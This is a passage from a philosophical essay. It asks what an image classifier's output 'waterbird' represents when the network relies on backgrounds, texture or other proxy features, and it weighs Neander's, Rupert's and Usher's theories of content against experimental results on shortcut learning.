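Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 22.1% for the network ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

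Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which they had repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the network's share of shape choices rose to 81%. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training images rather than the design of the network.

With 16 labels, this test separates fewer contents than the Waterbirds version. If "cat" meant something with both the shape and the texture of a cat, neither "cat" nor "elephant" would be true of the combined image. If it meant something with either, both labels could be true. The network has to choose a label anyway, so its choice does little to distinguish these two possibilities. The combined image also has no correct label, unlike a picture of a sparrow on a lake, and people were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

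### How a forced choice can exaggerate reliance

A network can follow one cue whenever two cues conflict and still classify images correctly without that cue. The network described earlier scores the bird (b) and the background (g) and outputs "waterbird" when 0.4b + 0.6g > 0.5. When a clear bird and a clear background conflict, the background determines the output, so a cue-conflict test could not distinguish this network from one that ignores birds. But if we replace the background with plain grey, and the network gives it a g of 0.5, the gull scores 0.7 and the sparrow 0.3. The network then labels both correctly from the bird alone.

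The usual way of reporting the results can also mislead. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, a 2026 paper, gives the standard formula as

shape bias = N(shape) / [N(shape) + N(texture)],

where N(shape) and N(texture) are the numbers of answers that match each cue. Answers that match neither drop out. If a network labelled 1,000 images and followed the shape in 100 and the texture in 300, its shape bias would be 25%, although texture had predicted fewer than a third of its answers. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

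Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add three criticisms of the images and the procedure. Style transfer carried over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also covered the background with texture, which gave networks that add up local evidence more evidence for the texture's category. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. A control experiment in the original study lends some support to the criticism about backgrounds. When Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with texture and left the rest of the image white, the networks preferred texture less strongly, though they warn that these images are harder to interpret.

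Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories to test networks and twenty people. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up smaller parts. They smoothed away texture with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

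| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. The human results also show that people can strongly prefer a feature without relying on it much. They chose the shape almost every time in the conflict test, yet lost only 3.5% of their accuracy when the 3 × 3 shuffle disrupted the shape.

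However, the treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a sample of images, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Some of the difference between the basic ResNet-50's 79.5% and its 27.6% may therefore reflect this difference in strength. The comparison with people is more reliable, since they saw the same shuffled images and still recognised most of them.

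The two groups also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a mass of bottles as a texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues count the form of a part as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with the view that older CNNs relied on small-scale features of objects more than people do, which is a weaker claim than that they classified by texture alone.

Later work has not ended the dispute. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a conflict test on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, in which standard networks still mostly followed texture. Networks guided by language during training followed shape much more often. This agrees with the result for CLIP in the table, but the test again forced a choice between shape and texture, so it doesn't show how well the standard networks would do without texture.

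It isn't always clear that texture is a proxy feature. A network that recognises a ploughed field by its furrows, for example, isn't taking a shortcut. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than networks trained on ordinary photographs. They suggest that texture-like patterns define many of the categories in these images, such as fields and residential areas.

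### Changing the background

Backgrounds are a better test of the waterbird case because a background is not part of the animal. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on these classes got 96.3% of the original test images right, but only 75.6% when each background came from a randomly chosen class.

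Some of that loss of 20.7 percentage points comes from the damage that cutting and pasting does to an image, rather than from misleading backgrounds. The network's accuracy was 89.9% when the new background came from the same class as the object. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure the effect of the background as the difference between 89.9% and 75.6%, or 14.3 points. This difference ranged from about 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes, and from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet.

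With random backgrounds, these networks matched the object's label between 54% and 78% of the time. A network that correctly applied a concept of backgrounds alone would have matched it about one time in nine, or 11%. These networks were therefore mostly responding to the object, and the five-step argument for correct application fails here at its second step, which says that the proxy feature caused the response.

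In Xiao and colleagues' study, the backgrounds in the original photographs rarely misled the network and more often helped it. For about 35% of the images, the network needed the background to answer correctly. Networks trained only on backgrounds reached 40 to 50% accuracy, so backgrounds contain enough information to predict many labels. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers could also find a background that made a network answer with the background's class, but they chose the worst background out of many.

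Removing the background leaves a blank one, which can also affect a network's answer. In one of Xiao and colleagues' illustrations, a network recognised an insect in the original photograph but not on black. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three plain backgrounds as controls: black, white and random noise with a natural mixture of coarse and fine detail. If a network recognises an object on all three, the object itself must be supplying most of the evidence.

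### Horses and a source tag

A Fisher-vector classifier provides a clearer case of control by a proxy feature. This older kind of program summarises small patches of an image statistically and applies a linear rule to the summary. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared one with a deep neural network. Both had learned from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On photographs of horses, the older classifier scored 80.5 and the network 81.6, out of a perfect 100.

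To see what each classifier used, Lapuschkin and colleagues gave every pixel a relevance score, with the scores adding up to the classifier's output. For some horse photographs, the older classifier's highest scores fell on a small source tag in a lower corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, apparently unnoticed while the collection served as a benchmark. When the researchers edited the tag out of one of these photographs, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, its answer changed to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the deep network's answers. That network's shortcut was to identify aeroplanes partly from the plain blue strips added to make their photographs square.

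Even in the older classifier, "horse" could not simply mean "source tag", because about four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the relevance maps automatically, they found four patterns. The classifier used the horse and rider in one, hurdles and other signs of a riding event in another, and the tag in the other two, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. If whatever caused the response in training determined what "horse" means, it would mean something like "horse and rider, or hurdles, or source tag". The classifier would then have been right about the sports car, but only under a concept we could hardly have described without first studying its answers.

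### Recognising a friend by her coat

Suppose you see a red coat across a railway station and think your friend has arrived, but a stranger is wearing it. The coat controls your response, but your thought is about your friend, so you are mistaken about her even though you are right about the coat.

The people in the texture experiment went by shape, which is also only a cue to being a cat. A stone cat has the right shape, but nobody concludes that the word "cat" covers stone cats. If a network's reliance on texture were enough to show that its output means "cat-textured thing", then people's reliance on shape would show that they mean "cat-shaped thing" by "cat".

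Someone who thinks the network is right can reply that, in the coat example, the content of your thought comes from already knowing your friend's face and voice, whereas a network that learned "waterbird" from backgrounds had no earlier knowledge of waterbirds. A closer comparison might be Clever Hans, the horse after whom Lapuschkin and colleagues named their paper. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans seemed to understand language but was relying on the questioner's subtle facial expressions, and could not answer without seeing the face. Few people would say that Hans was thinking about the question and using the face as evidence of the answer.

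Dretske, whose later theory says that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, considered an even simpler case. Certain ocean bacteria thrive only without oxygen and contain tiny magnets that align with magnetic north, which leads the bacteria down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death, which amounts to a cue-conflict test. Have the bacteria misrepresented where the oxygen-free sediment is, or correctly indicated the local magnetic field? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske thought that the magnets' function was indeterminate between the two.

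A second way of finding the sediment, such as a light sensor, would not remove the difficulty, because the state might then indicate "magnetic north or dim light". The horse classifier's several strategies can be redescribed in the same way. Dretske proposed that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, so that no fixed list of cues could be what it represents instead. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete when the creature dies, because it stops learning. A classifier's list is complete once its developers stop updating its parameters.

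### Neander's toad

Karen Neander's theory gives a definite answer in cases like these. Frogs and toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which in their natural surroundings are often nutritious. On Neander's theory, their visual states represent what natural selection favoured their visual system for responding to. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else. A toad's eyes and brain aren't sensitive to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected them for responding to it. Evolution selected them for responding to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the toad's visual state represents. The usefulness of food explains why evolution favoured this response, but it isn't part of what the state represents.

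The toad is therefore not wrong when it snaps at a small black pellet rolled past it. But if a large, looming object produced the same state, that state would be false. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage do try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary creatures called kimu shows how Neander's theory differs from Ruth Millikan's, on which a state represents the condition that made its use beneficial. Kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning towards the red of the sunrise, and this keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Neander's theory, their inner state represents red. Millikan accepts that on her theory it means that there are fewer predators in that direction. If someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would run to it. Both philosophers could predict this, but Neander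 would count it as a correct response to red and Millikan as a fatal error about predators, so this cue-conflict test would not decide between them.

Neander's verdict on the toad supports the view that the network is right about water. But her theory also allows a system to detect one thing by means of another. When you see a chair, light from the chair reaches your eyes first, yet you represent the chair, not the light. Her rule is that a state represents a distant thing C, rather than a nearer item P in the same causal chain, if selection favoured the system for producing that state in response to C, and favoured its response to P only as a means of responding to C. Your visual system responds to light as a means of responding to chairs, and not the reverse.

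### What the network would need

On Neander's theory, a network can detect waterbirds by their backgrounds only if waterbirds affect its output. In Waterbirds, the designers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds, so no bird caused the water behind it. If a network uses only the background, erasing the bird doesn't change its answer. Such a network doesn't respond to birds, so Neander's rule about nearer and more distant causes doesn't apply. The same is true of a network that identifies horses by the source tag, because horses don't cause tags to appear on photographs. Shea's theory requires only a correlation that explains the network's success, so on that theory even a background-only network could represent waterbirds.

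On Neander's theory, there is a stronger case that a network represents cats if it responds to texture than if it responds to background, because a cat's fur causes the texture in a photograph of the cat. One could say that training favoured a response to the texture as a means of responding to cats. But a fly also causes the small, dark, moving patch that the toad sees, and Neander doesn't conclude that the toad represents flies. The network might label a cushion with a realistic fur pattern "cat", much as the toad snaps at the pellet. Neander's theory covers only perceptual states, and it leaves open how a system comes to represent kinds of animal whose members share more than their looks. If the network's output is like the toad's visual state, the texture may be all that it represents.

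If the network uses the cue as a means to labelling the object, its reliance on the cue should also depend on the cue's connection with the category. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with random backgrounds, its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the test sets that kept the object, whatever they did to the background. When Geirhos and colleagues made texture uninformative, the network mostly followed shape. In both cases, training stopped favouring the cue once it no longer went with the object's label. But the same algorithm would have favoured backgrounds if the labels had followed them. What training favours depends on the labels, so these results support this account only for those who already accept that the labels set the network's task.

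A person who goes by a coat also differs from a network that uses only backgrounds. Once you are close enough to see the stranger's face, it outweighs the coat. Some networks can do something similar. If we swap the weights in the earlier example, so that the network outputs "waterbird" when 0.6b + 0.4g > 0.5, a clear sparrow on open water scores 0.4 and the network labels it "landbird". The background decides the label only when the bird is hard to make out. A blurred sparrow with b = 0.5 scores 0.7 on the lake, so the network labels it "waterbird". Xiao and colleagues note that people also use backgrounds this way when an object is blurry or distorted. We would naturally say that this network is wrong about the blurred sparrow, just as you were wrong about your friend. In a network that uses only the background, no view of the bird could outweigh the water, so its answers give us no reason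 to think it uses the water as evidence of anything else.

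## Whether the training distribution alone picks out one concept

If a network uses both the bird and the background to classify an image, knowing what it responds to isn't enough to assign its output a single content. On statistical theories of content, a state represents whichever kind of thing scores best on a measure of how often the two occur together. If this worked for Waterbirds, we could find the content of "waterbird" from the training records without asking what the designers wanted.

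### Counting what triggers the output

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, considers terms in a person's language of thought, the inner code in which some philosophers believe we think. He proposes that such a term refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. For a kind K and a term t, he defines a success rate:

success rate = (times that Ks caused t) / (times that Ks caused any term).

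Horses may cause only 5% of someone's "horse" thoughts, because conversations and other thoughts cause the rest. But when a horse causes this person to have a thought, the thought is "horse" perhaps 99% of the time. A cow on a dark night occasionally causes a "horse" thought too, but cows usually cause other thoughts, so their rate is low and the "horse" thought is false of the cow. The thought refers to horses as long as their rate is significantly higher than any other, even if it isn't high.

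Rupert applies this rule only when the thinker has no intentions that fix what the term refers to. His example is an infant's early representation of objects. An image classifier has no such intentions, so the rule seems to fit it better than it fits most adult thoughts.

When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way until it converged, it classified every training image correctly, including those in the smallest group. It therefore labelled all 1,113 images of waterbirds "waterbird", but only 1,057 of the 1,241 images with water backgrounds. The table compares the four candidate contents for this network. The last column gives the mutual information between each candidate and the output, which is how much learning whether the candidate is present reduces our uncertainty about the output, in bits.

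| Candidate | Training images | Share that got the output "waterbird" | Share of "waterbird" outputs it was true of | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,113 | 100% | 100% | 0.78 bits |
| Water background | 1,241 | 85.2% | 95.0% | 0.54 bits |
| Waterbird and water background | 1,057 | 100% | 95.0% | 0.69 bits |
| Waterbird or water background | 1,297 | 85.8% | 100% | 0.62 bits |

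Rupert's success rate corresponds to the first column of percentages. Waterbird scores higher than the background on this measure, but it ties with the narrower concept, a waterbird on water, and with any other category that contains only waterbirds, such as gulls. Dretske's definition of information uses the second column, where waterbird ties with the wider concept and with any other category that includes all waterbirds, such as birds in general. Mutual information accounts for both kinds of mismatch, and only waterbird gets the top score.

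Marius Usher's theory, which he set out in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), is based on mutual information. On this theory, a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, reduce the theory to two conditions. A state R represents S if

1. P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every other thing S′, and
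2. P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every other state R′.

The second condition prevents a state that responds to all mammals from representing dogs if the system has another state that indicates dogs better. It doesn't help with Waterbirds, where all four candidates are more common with the output "waterbird" than with "landbird". The first condition is the same comparison as Rupert's, so waterbird still ties with gull. To break the tie, we would need to use the average over all outcomes that the table gives instead of comparing individual probabilities.

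Rupert can exclude the narrower concept because a waterbird on water isn't a natural kind. But waterbirds may not be one either, since the designers' list includes albatrosses, mallards and grebes, which are not especially closely related. Water is a natural kind, and so is each species. Every species has a success rate of 100% in training, so if only species and water are eligible, the species tie for the highest rate, and the output refers to none of them until new images show which species the network recognises best. Rupert counts natural properties as natural kinds, so he could perhaps include waterbirds because ecologists study them as a group. Restricting the candidates to natural kinds works better for cows, since a cow belongs to a natural kind and cows on grass don't form a narrower one.

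### Occurring together and causing

The table counts how often things occurred together, but Rupert's success rates depend on what caused the output. His test counts a gull as a cause only if the output would not have occurred without the gull's effect on the network. The training records don't include this information, so someone has to alter the images and run the network again to get it.

Rupert's test can give odd results when either cue alone would be enough. Suppose the earlier network, which outputs "waterbird" when 0.4b + 0.6g > 0.5, is shown a clear gull on open water. It gives the same output if we erase only the gull or replace only the water with grey, so by the test neither the gull nor the water caused the output. Most of the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water might then be excluded from both success rates, and the content would depend on the 240 mismatched images.

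The result is clearer for a network that uses only the background. Birds never cause its outputs, and Rupert stipulates a success rate of zero for such cases. On his account, the output "waterbird" therefore refers to water, even though waterbirds accompanied that output in 95% of cases.

### New images

The training record would look the same for any network that fitted every label, including one that recognised the 240 exceptions by accidental details of the photographs. Usher's theory avoids this problem because it makes content depend on how a system classifies things now. *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (Usher, 2004) describes an experiment in which monkeys learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs. Some of their brain cells came to respond to cats. When the experimenters changed the task, some of these cells began to respond to long-legged animals instead. Usher holds that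 they now represent long-legged animals, whereas he thinks a theory based on history would probably imply that they still represent cats.

Usher recommends measuring what a system is disposed to do in a neutral context, where circumstances that favour one candidate balance those that favour another. A neutral context matters because a success rate depends on the images as well as the network. A perfect bird classifier would label 85% of the images with water backgrounds "waterbird" in the Waterbirds training set, but only 22% in the test set, which has 642 waterbirds and 2,255 landbirds on water according to *ExMap*.

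For a neutral context, we can use equal numbers of images from the four groups. The bird's success rate is then the average of the network's accuracy on waterbirds on water and on waterbirds on land. The water's success rate is the average of its accuracy on waterbirds on water and its error rate on landbirds on water. Accuracy on waterbirds on water counts equally towards both, so it cancels out:

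bird's rate − water's rate = (accuracy on waterbirds on land + accuracy on landbirds on water − 1) / 2.

The comparison of probabilities therefore favors the bird if the network's average accuracy on the two mismatched groups is above 50%. This makes the comparison a cue-conflict test with a pass mark of 50%.

Sagawa and colleagues' standard network classified 97.3% of new images correctly on average, weighted to match the training set, and 60.0% in its worst group. Its accuracy was therefore at least 60% in both mismatched groups, and its labels were tied more closely to the bird than to the water, by at least ten percentage points. On Usher's theory, this network represents birds and is wrong when it labels a landbird on a lake "waterbird".

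*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) reports a harder test, in which 90% of the birds matched their backgrounds in training but only 10% did in the test. A standard network scored 66%, compared with 90% for one trained on evenly mixed images. The paper concludes, surely correctly, that the standard network used the background. But even if that network classified every matching image correctly, it must also have classified at least 62% of the mismatched ones correctly. A network that used only the background would have scored about 10%. So a network can rely on the background enough to score 24 points lower, and its output still represents birds by this measure.

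A stronger correlation changes the result. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with six strengths of correlation between bird and background. From the weakest correlation to the strongest, the worst-group accuracy of standard training fell from 84.4% to 30.3%, and its mean accuracy over the groups fell from 93.1% to 66.8%. If the network trained with the strongest correlation classified nearly all the matching images correctly, it was right about only a third or so of the mismatched ones. Averaged over the groups, its output would then agree with the background about 15 percentage points more often than with the bird, making it a largely accurate classifier of backgrounds.

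With a perfect confound, all four candidates tie on every measure in the training record, but new images can still separate them. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), a network trained without the mismatched groups correctly classified 38.4% of the images in its worst group. The network's accuracy in the other mismatched group would have to be above 61.6% for the bird to match its answers better than the background does, averaged over the two groups.

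Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network with a strong penalty on large parameters, which stopped it from fitting every training image. It classified 95.7% of new images correctly on average, but only 21.3% in its worst group. On the training images, its accuracy in the worst group was 35.7%, which must mean that it classified 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land correctly. If the same group was worst on new images and the network usually recognised landbirds on water, then its output "waterbird" mostly picked out waterbirds on water. This is the best evidence so far that a network learned a narrower concept. But choosing the concept with the highest success rate favours narrow concepts too easily, because the rate may be higher still for large, well-lit gulls on open water.

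### Errors that are too frequent

The 50% pass mark has the strange consequence that a network can never be wrong about more than half of the mismatched images, however much it relies on the background. Suppose a network classifies 51% of these images by the bird and the rest by the background. Its output then represents birds, and it is wrong about the 49% it classifies by the background. If a little more training reduces the 51% to 49%, its output represents water, and it is wrong about the 49% it classifies by the bird.

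Artiga and Sebastián raise this kind of objection against Usher and Rupert. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, so predators avoid them. Suppose that bees and droneflies each trigger a state in a predator 60% of the time, and that 60% of these insects are droneflies. The two tie on Usher's first condition, although the state seems to represent bees. If bees then evolved to look slightly different from how they look now, droneflies would score higher. The state would mean "dronefly", and we could no longer explain why the predator avoids droneflies, which it could safely eat. Artiga and Sebastián note that Rupert seems willing to accept a similar result about an animal choosing a mate.

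They conclude that a theory of function must supplement information, or perhaps replace it. For the predator, the function is clear because stings explain why it avoids bees. A Waterbirds network does nothing further with its output, so the equivalent explanation has to come from the labels used to train it.

Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, are more optimistic. If a belief has a certain content whenever the two are positively correlated, the belief can obviously be false, because a positive correlation has exceptions. They also suggest comparing claims about meaning with the Akaike Information Criterion, a statistical score for models:

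AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, L is the highest probability that the model can give the data, and a lower score is better. If "waterbird or water background" needs a separate parameter for each of its two parts, the criterion counts against it whenever a simpler candidate fits equally well. But "waterbird" and "water background" presumably need the same number of parameters. Under a perfect confound they also fit the training data equally well, so the criterion can't choose between them.

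Isaac (2018) connects error with a failure of ergodicity, roughly the assumption in information theory that a long enough sample from a source has the same statistics as the source. If a photographer starts taking pictures of cows on beaches, the statistics of the earlier photographs no longer hold. This may help to explain why a state that carried reliable information starts to be wrong. But when cows and grass are perfectly confounded in the earlier photographs, those statistics connect the output with grass as closely as with cows.

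### Different networks from the same data

If the training distribution alone fixed a concept, every network trained on it would have that concept. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained fifty ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training, such as the starting parameters. The networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy on pixelated or otherwise degraded images varied much more.

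This doesn't show that the fifty networks had different concepts. Two people can mean the same thing by "cow" even if one of them is better at recognising cows in fog. Networks that follow different rules on clear inputs would be stronger evidence.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer. On ordinary test sentences, the models' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A model that always assumed that a sentence follows from another with the same words would have scored 0% on these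 pairs, so some models followed this shortcut completely and others often didn't.

These models gave opposite answers about the same short, clear sentences. If their shared training distribution fixed a single concept for the answer "it follows", some of the models were wrong. If that was the narrower or different concept behind the shortcut, the models that resisted the shortcut were the wrong ones. So it can't be true both that the distribution alone fixed the concept and that every model applied it correctly.

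Someone who calls every answer correct has to say that each training run produced its own concept. The causal-responsibility condition allows this, because it depends on which property caused the response in a particular network. But then the order of a network's training examples helps determine what its outputs mean. If two Waterbirds networks gave different labels to a landbird on a lake, they would not contradict each other, since one label would refer to the bird and the other to the water. And when developers average the outputs of several networks to improve accuracy, as they often do, they may be combining outputs that refer to different properties.

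Agreement between networks wouldn't settle which concept they had learned either, because they could all have learned the same shortcut. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related point about the claim that large models are converging on a single representation of reality. The evidence for this claim comes from checking whether different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren argue that we can't infer what a state represents from such patterns, because of the disjunction problem. They also discuss a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, which found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations, and that much of the apparent convergence disappeared after correcting for this.

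### Why networks prefer some features

When several rules fit the training data, networks are more likely to learn some than others. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the labels. The networks came to represent mainly one feature, usually the one that a linear rule could best extract from the untrained network. In some cases, an easy feature even suppressed a harder one that predicted the labels better. The water background in Waterbirds may be such an easy feature.

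In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on data in which several cues predicted the labels equally well. The networks still preferred some cues, such as colour, to others. The researchers found that far more parameter settings rely on the preferred cues than on the others, so training is more likely to arrive at one of those settings.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the labels from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the paper's artificial datasets, linear models were relatively unbiased, but networks with even one layer of nonlinear units relied too much on a more available but less predictive feature.

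Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that linear networks can also have such a bias if most of the training images share the shortcut. Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how adjusting a network's parameters to fit one input changes its outputs for others. For very wide networks trained with a squared-error loss, the difference between the labels Y and the outputs f splits into components, each of which shrinks at its own rate:

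⟨vᵢ, Y − f⟩ = e^(−ηλᵢt) ⟨vᵢ, Y⟩.

Here vᵢ is the direction of a component, λᵢ is its eigenvalue, η is the learning rate and t is the training time. Suppose the eigenvalue for the background is four times as large as the one for the bird. When the difference for the bird has fallen to 37% of its original size, the difference for the background has fallen to 2%.

Lim and colleagues find that components with larger eigenvalues can also have more influence on the output after training. They model the data as clusters of points. In the simplest case, the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, and the size of the weight that a linear network gives to a cluster's direction is

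w = πm / (V + πm²),

where π is the share of the data in that cluster, m is the distance of its centre from the origin and V is the average scatter within the clusters. If m is 1 and V is 0.5, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 10% gets 0.17. If there were no scatter, both would get a weight of 1. The network therefore favours the majority because the data are both unbalanced and spread out.

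In a small nonlinear network trained on Waterbirds, the components with large eigenvalues mostly concerned the background. This helps explain how a network can fit all 240 exceptions and still misclassify new ones. It explains less when the confound is perfect, because there are then no exceptions and so no minority clusters for the network to neglect.

Ease of learning explains why a network ends up with one rule rather than another, but it doesn't make that rule correct. A theory of content could hold that an output represents whichever property is easiest to learn among those that fit the training labels. This would resemble Lewis's appeal to naturalness, except that each kind of learner would have its own ranking of properties. However, some training runs produce a network that relies mostly on a harder property. Suppose nine networks out of ten learn to follow the water and the tenth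 follows the bird. On this theory, all ten networks' outputs represent water, so the tenth would be wrong to call a landbird on a lake "landbird", even though that answer matches both the bird it follows and the label.

### Choosing a rule after training

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method for learning several rules from the same data. They give one network several output layers, called heads, and train each to fit the training labels. They also train the heads to make predictions that are as independent of one another as possible on unlabelled images from a new population, where the background doesn't always match the type of bird. They then choose a head by using a few labels for the new images or by looking at which parts of an image each head relies on. Their test data included a version of Waterbirds in which background perfectly predicts bird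 type in the training set. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) uses a similar approach, training pairs of networks on Waterbirds to disagree on other data.

If this method produced two heads from the 4,555 matching images, one that classifies by the bird and one that classifies by the background, both would have the same training labels and classify every one of those images correctly. The label for a single image of a landbird on a lake would be enough to choose between them, and choosing a head would not change its parameters.

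If the five-step argument is right, the two heads already had different contents, and the extra label only told the developers which head they wanted. But the contents can't have come from the labelled images, which were the same for both heads. The method created the difference by training them to make different predictions on unlabelled images, and the random starting parameters may have determined which head relied on the bird.

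According to the functional argument, both heads have the same content, because both learned from labels that people assigned by looking at the birds. The head that follows the background was therefore wrong about the landbird on the lake before anyone rejected it. But the labelled images alone aren't enough to establish this conclusion either. As in the example of the two labelling teams, people who looked only at the backgrounds would have produced the same labels.

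When the confound is perfect, images and labels alone don't determine what an output means. To argue that the network correctly uses a narrower concept, a defender has to add facts about the learner, such as its starting parameters. A critic who says the network is wrong about the intended category has to add facts about how the labels were produced. In the full Waterbirds training set, however, the 240 exceptions to the confound are evidence for the critic and not the defender, because the only candidate concept that matches every label is the one that makes the network wrong about the landbird on the lake.

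## Whether the network also represents the intended category and could correct itself

When a network trained on the Waterbirds dataset labels a landbird on a lake "waterbird", an earlier stage of its processing may have represented the bird correctly as a landbird. The error would then look like a misjudgement of correct information. Researchers can look for such a stage by reading the network's internal states and replacing parts of the network.

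### Retraining only the last layer

In an ordinary image classifier, the earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer scores each label by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained networks on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced only the last layer, fitting the new one to a small set of images in which the four groups were equally common.

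Accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, reached 91.4%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network has to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the images show blond men. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy, weighted to match the training set, fell by about four points on both datasets, presumably because the proxy feature helps with images like those in training.

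The original last layer could also use the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on birds against a plain grey background, without retraining anything. They also trained networks to label the background and tested them on backgrounds with no bird. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

| Images in training whose bird and background match | Bird task, normal images | Bird task, bird on grey | Background task, normal images | Background task, background alone |
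|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 93.1% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% | 36.1% | 92.7% |

In the last row the confound is perfect, so the two tasks have the same training labels under different names. This puts the earlier example of the two labelling teams into practice. If both tasks used the same images, the networks differ only by chance, and we can treat them as a single network that classifies both birds and backgrounds well when shown either alone.

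We can also estimate what the network does when the bird and background conflict. Its label for a mismatched image matches one or the other, so within each mismatched group its accuracies on the two tasks must add up to 100%. Its 38.4% accuracy on birds and 36.1% on backgrounds don't add up to 100%, so they must come from different groups. In one group the network follows the background 61.6% of the time, and in the other it follows the bird 63.9% of the time. Averaged over the two groups, it follows the bird about 51% of the time. Two training runs could easily differ by more than the one point separating that from a tie.

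Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a whole image is close to the sum of two separate scores:

score(image) ≈ score(bird alone) + score.

The imaginary network that scores the bird and the background and adds the scores using fixed weights is therefore a reasonable simplification of a real one.

These results have limits. The Waterbirds networks started from parameters trained on ImageNet, whose categories include many kinds of bird, so some of the bird features probably existed before training on Waterbirds began. On a learning-period account, the earlier training could determine the content of those features, while the later training determines the content of the output "waterbird". Retraining the last layer was also less effective at reducing reliance on texture. It raised a network's share of shape choices from 21.4% to 34.0%, far less than training the whole network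 on repainted photographs did.

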